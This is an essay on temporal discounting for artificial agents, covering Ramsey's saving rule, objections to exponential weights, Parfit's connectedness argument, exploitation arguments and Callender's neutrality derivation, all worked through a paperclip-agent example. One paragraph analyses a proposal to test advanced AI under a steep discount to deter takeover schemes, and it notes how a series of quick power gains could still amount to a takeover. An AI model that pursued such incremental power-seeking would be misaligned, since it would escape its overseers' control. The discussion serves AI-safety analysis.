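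Ramsey's rule requires a lot of saving. The amount saved, multiplied by the value of the last pound spent, should equal the gap between Bliss and current enjoyment. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 gives it an enjoyment of 3 on a scale where Bliss is 8, and another pound would add about 1/60. Saving £300 satisfies the rule because 300/60 is 5, the gap between 3 and 8. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

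The sacrifice is troubling because people have to go without so that later people can have more. An agent that only counts units gives up only units, so the sacrifice is not a reason for it to discount.

Ramsey had sounded different three years earlier. In an after-dinner talk, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound interest "is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey had changed his mind or was just more careful in print. Dasgupta finds the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion more convincing, that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate while the paper was about the rate for public decisions.

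### What a 5% rate implies

A discount factor of 0.95 per year implies that a poor family's need for clean water is 5% less important if it arises next year. Because the discount compounds, it also implies that saving one person from torture today is worth more than saving 168 people from torture a century from now, or a googol (10¹⁰⁰) people 4,490 years from now. Opponents consider such discounting as arbitrary as caring less about people because of their race.

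People borrow and lend at 5%, but that doesn't show they have a time preference of about this size, because interest, like Goetz's discount rate, needn't reflect a time preference. And even if someone is impatient about her own meals, that doesn't entitle her to discount another family's water.

The weights look even stranger if we extend them into the past, where they grow with distance. The Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, saving him would have been worth more than saving three billion people in 2026. Callender similarly points out that exponential weights extended backwards would make us care more about the distant past than the recent past, which we don't. A discounter can avoid this by giving past events some other weight, or none, but then how much a person's suffering counts depends on when the discounter judges it.

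These objections are about people, and they matter when choosing a public policy or a goal for an agent that acts on people's behalf. They don't show that an agent with γ = 0.95 is mistaken to value later paperclips less, because doing so wrongs nobody.

### Cut-offs and travel into the past

A designer who wants finite totals could instead have the agent value all units equally for 1,000 years and ignore any that come later. Such an agent would agree to destroy the galaxy in year 1,001 in exchange for one extra unit before the cut-off.

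Ignoring everything after a cut-off is less of a problem for an agent that tries to give people what they want. If people in year 999 don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, the agent has a reason to prevent the explosion. An agent that only counts units has no such reason, because units in the last year count in full even if they are about to vanish. Moving the cut-off by a single period can also change what an agent does. In the running example, an agent that counts only the first 1,010 periods never builds the stock, while one that counts 1,011 starts immediately.

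Exponential weights create a different problem if travel into the past is possible. With γ = 0.95, a unit delivered 1,000 periods ago would be worth about 1.9 × 10²² units today. If the agent saw a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of sending one unit back that far, it would value the chance at about 189 units. This value grows without limit as the trip gets longer, so the agent might spend everything it had on searching for a wormhole into the past.

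The agent wouldn't search if it were certain that such trips were impossible, or if its discount function didn't cover the past. An agent with no pure time preference would also want to send a unit back 1,000 periods if it could invest at 5% per period, because the unit would have grown to about 1.5 × 10²¹ units by now.

Agents that don't discount have extravagant incentives too. If the universe will eventually become too cold to support anything of value, they would give up any finite number of units for even the smallest chance of escaping to a place where their stock could last forever. Capping an agent's total value would limit both incentives but make the agent timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

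### What expected-utility theory leaves open

Expected-utility theory constrains how an agent pursues what it values, but not what it values. David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Modern economists mostly agree that preferences can conflict with one another but that no preference is irrational on its own. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a preprint of a 2023 paper by Callender, anyone who wants to rule out discounting altogether probably has to give up this view.

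Philosophers such as John Rawls reject discounting for time alone, because they think a difference in time is not in itself a reason to care more or less about something. Others reply that an agent sometimes has to choose without a reason. Callender gives the example of someone who would enjoy the opera equally this month or next month. It isn't irrational for that person to go this month simply because she feels like it. But this example only shows that time may break a tie, whereas the agent in the running example lets time outweigh 100 units per period forever.

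Still, an agent whose goal is to maximise discounted units has no reason to want a different goal. If the agent with γ = 0.95 made itself perfectly patient, it would build the stock and give up the single units, which would be a very bad outcome by its present weights.

Because the theory leaves the discount rate open, the designer of an artificial agent can choose it. One proposal is to test advanced AI with a discount so steep that long schemes aren't worthwhile. Suppose the weight the AI gives a paperclip halves with each second of delay. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so on a generous estimate, taking over the world might yield 10³⁰ paperclips, or about 2¹⁰⁰. An AI that could have one paperclip now would reject any takeover that needed more than about 100 seconds. It would have no reason to remove its discount, as long as the weights were exponential. But it would still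 start a long scheme if it gave up nothing by doing so, and a series of quick gains in power could add up to a takeover even if the AI never planned one. It might also gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous immediate prize, and it would care very little about harm that followed a few seconds after its actions. Testers might learn little about how the same AI would behave if it were patient enough to be useful.

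### Weaker ties to a later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a reason to discount that doesn't depend on time alone. Ahmed explains in *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018) that Parfit thought a person's special concern for her future rests partly on direct psychological connections between her present and future selves, such as lasting memories, beliefs and character traits. Fewer of these connections survive over longer periods, so Parfit concluded that she can rationally care less about her more distant future.

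Ahmed objects that such connections break at different rates. Suppose a person gives equal weight to her memories and her character traits, and each day loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits. Judged from today, a benefit on day 2 is worth 68% as much as the same benefit on day 1, while a benefit on day 3 is worth 72% as much as one on day 2. Her weights, like Weitzman's averages, aren't exponential, because the longer-lasting traits make up a growing share of the connections that remain.

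Parfit also cared about continuity, meaning a chain of strong connections from each day to the next. It can link a person to a distant self with whom she shares hardly any memories. If she based a tenth of her concern on continuity, the weight she gave future units would never fall below 0.1 while she lived. If she also lived forever, a permanent stock would be infinitely valuable to her.

Parfit's argument doesn't apply to an agent that only counts units, because it doesn't care who will have them or what its future self will remember. The argument would apply if the units were the agent's own experiences. But such an agent could become more patient by preserving its memories and character, so it wouldn't be discounting merely because the experiences come later.

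### The argument from exploitation

Many economists think that an agent that discounts at all should use exponential weights, which means discounting at a constant rate. Ramsey gave a version of the argument in 1928. If people in 1928 discounted at a higher rate for the first fifty years than afterwards, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. He concluded that only a constant rate lets successive generations share the same system of preferences.

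After Strotz's theorem on time consistency, economists argued that an agent that keeps reversing its preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. In an example from Ahmed, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a Thursday unit at 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but by Tuesday she values it at 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
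| Before any trade | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, Alice gives up 20 Wednesday units for 30 Thursday units, which are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. On Tuesday, she gives up 40 Thursday units, now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, for 10 Wednesday units. She makes both trades willingly and ends up with 10 fewer units on each day.

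As Ahmed notes, Alice would accept both trades even if she saw them coming. If she refused on Monday, she would still trade on Tuesday and end up with 70 and 20 units. Judged on Monday, those units are worth 86, while 50 and 50 are worth 90. Foresight does help in other cases. Someone who would pay a dollar today to switch from option B to option A, and another dollar next year to switch back, can keep the first dollar.

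An agent can also avoid exploitation by attaching its weights to dates, so that it becomes more patient with age at exactly the rate needed to keep its preferences consistent. Ahmed asks why the length of a person's past should affect how much she cares about next week. For Sozou's agent, the past matters because its survival is evidence of a low hazard rate, but discounting for that risk isn't pure time preference.

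Callender doubts that being open to exploitation makes anyone irrational. To exploit an agent, a trader has to know when she will change her mind and what prices she will accept, and she may have good reason to think she will never meet such a trader. The preprint gives the example of a person who discounts at 5% in every period except one, when she discounts at 4.99%. Only a very unusual trader could profit from that difference.

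Callender also points out that people change for good reasons. If a woman bought a bright orange car because she preferred that colour ten years ago, we would find her strange, not rational. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good life, since an exponential discounter may spend a fortune in one weekend and regret it on Monday.

The point about changing tastes matters little for an agent that always values the same units. Such an agent can also harm itself even when no trader is involved, as the hyperbolic agent does when it keeps putting off the permanent stock.

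An exponential discounter avoids this kind of failure but can still end up poor. Ramsey imagines families that live forever and discount at different constant rates. In equilibrium, those with discount rates below the interest rate enjoy Bliss, and those with higher rates have just enough to stay alive.

### From neutrality to exponential weights

*Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender 2023) gives a different argument for exponential weights, though Callender doesn't fully endorse it. The argument uses three conditions from Halevy (2015). Suppose someone has to choose between $100 on one date and $120 a week later.

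- **Stationarity:** if both payments move a year further into the future, her present preference stays the same.
- **Consistency:** her preference stays the same as the two dates approach.
- **Invariance:** if the payments and the moment of choice all move by a year, her preference stays the same.

Any two of these conditions imply the third. With some standard assumptions, stationarity also implies exponential weights.

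Stationarity has little appeal by itself, so Callender derives it from consistency and invariance. Someone who doesn't care how far an event is from the present has consistent preferences, because only her distance from the event changes as time passes. Someone who doesn't care about calendar dates has invariant preferences. Both attitudes are forms of temporal neutrality, the view that a good thing's position in time doesn't matter in itself.

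Consistency and invariance both fail often in practice. Callender describes a 2017 study in rural Nigeria that questioned people twice. About 43% had inconsistent preferences, but only around half of those also violated stationarity. Violations of invariance were the most common. Some people had unexpectedly lost income between the two rounds, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

Calendar dates can matter, since champagne is worth more on a birthday than a week later. The philosopher Katie Steele suggests counting this as part of the value of birthday champagne, so that the discount function depends only on delay. Callender likes this reply, but in his 2021 paper he doubted that we can separate time from everything that comes with it. People age and die, and a preference that ignored all such changes might have little to do with how they should live.

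That doubt is weaker for the agent in the running example, which never ages, faces no risk and can't invest its units. If both forms of neutrality apply to this agent, its weights must be exponential. The same requirements would rule out Hutter's agent, whose horizon grows with age, because its preferences are consistent but not invariant.

Callender's argument allows γ = 0.95, γ = 0.9999 or no discounting at all, so it doesn't settle the discount rate. He also formulates a stricter neutrality condition that rules out discounting, because it doesn't let delivery dates affect a preference. Under this condition, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer the red car even if it came in a hundred years and the blue one came today. The two weaker conditions get much of their appeal from the idea that position in time is irrelevant, and anyone who fully accepts that idea has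 a reason not to discount at all.

### Comparisons that hold at any rate

An agent that can't settle on a discount rate can still make some choices. The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to long-term comparisons that come out the same whatever the rate is. For example, suppose the agent has decided to build the permanent stock, has a 50% chance of success, and can afford one improvement. Each improvement multiplies the stock's value as follows:

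| Improvement | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of success to 60% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Make the stock 10% larger | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Finish 10 periods sooner | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

A better chance of success beats a larger stock here at every discount factor γ, because both improvements multiply the same stream of units and the discount weights cancel when the two are compared. Finishing sooner shifts the stream in time, so its rank depends on γ. It is the best improvement at γ = 0.95 and the worst at γ = 0.999.

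The choice between K units now and a stock of S units later usually depends on the discount rate. But if the K units last and K is at least as large as S, the agent should take them at any rate, because it will have more units during the delay than if it had waited for the stock, and never fewer afterward.

A more general test compares the streams' running totals. If one stream's undiscounted total is never lower than the other's, no agent whose weights stay level or fall with time will prefer the other stream. For the first 1,010 periods of the running example, the builder's total is lower than that of an agent taking one unit per period. After that it is higher, so the choice depends on the discount rate. If the work yielded one unit per period, the builder's total would never be lower, and any agent that gave every period some weight would build the stock.
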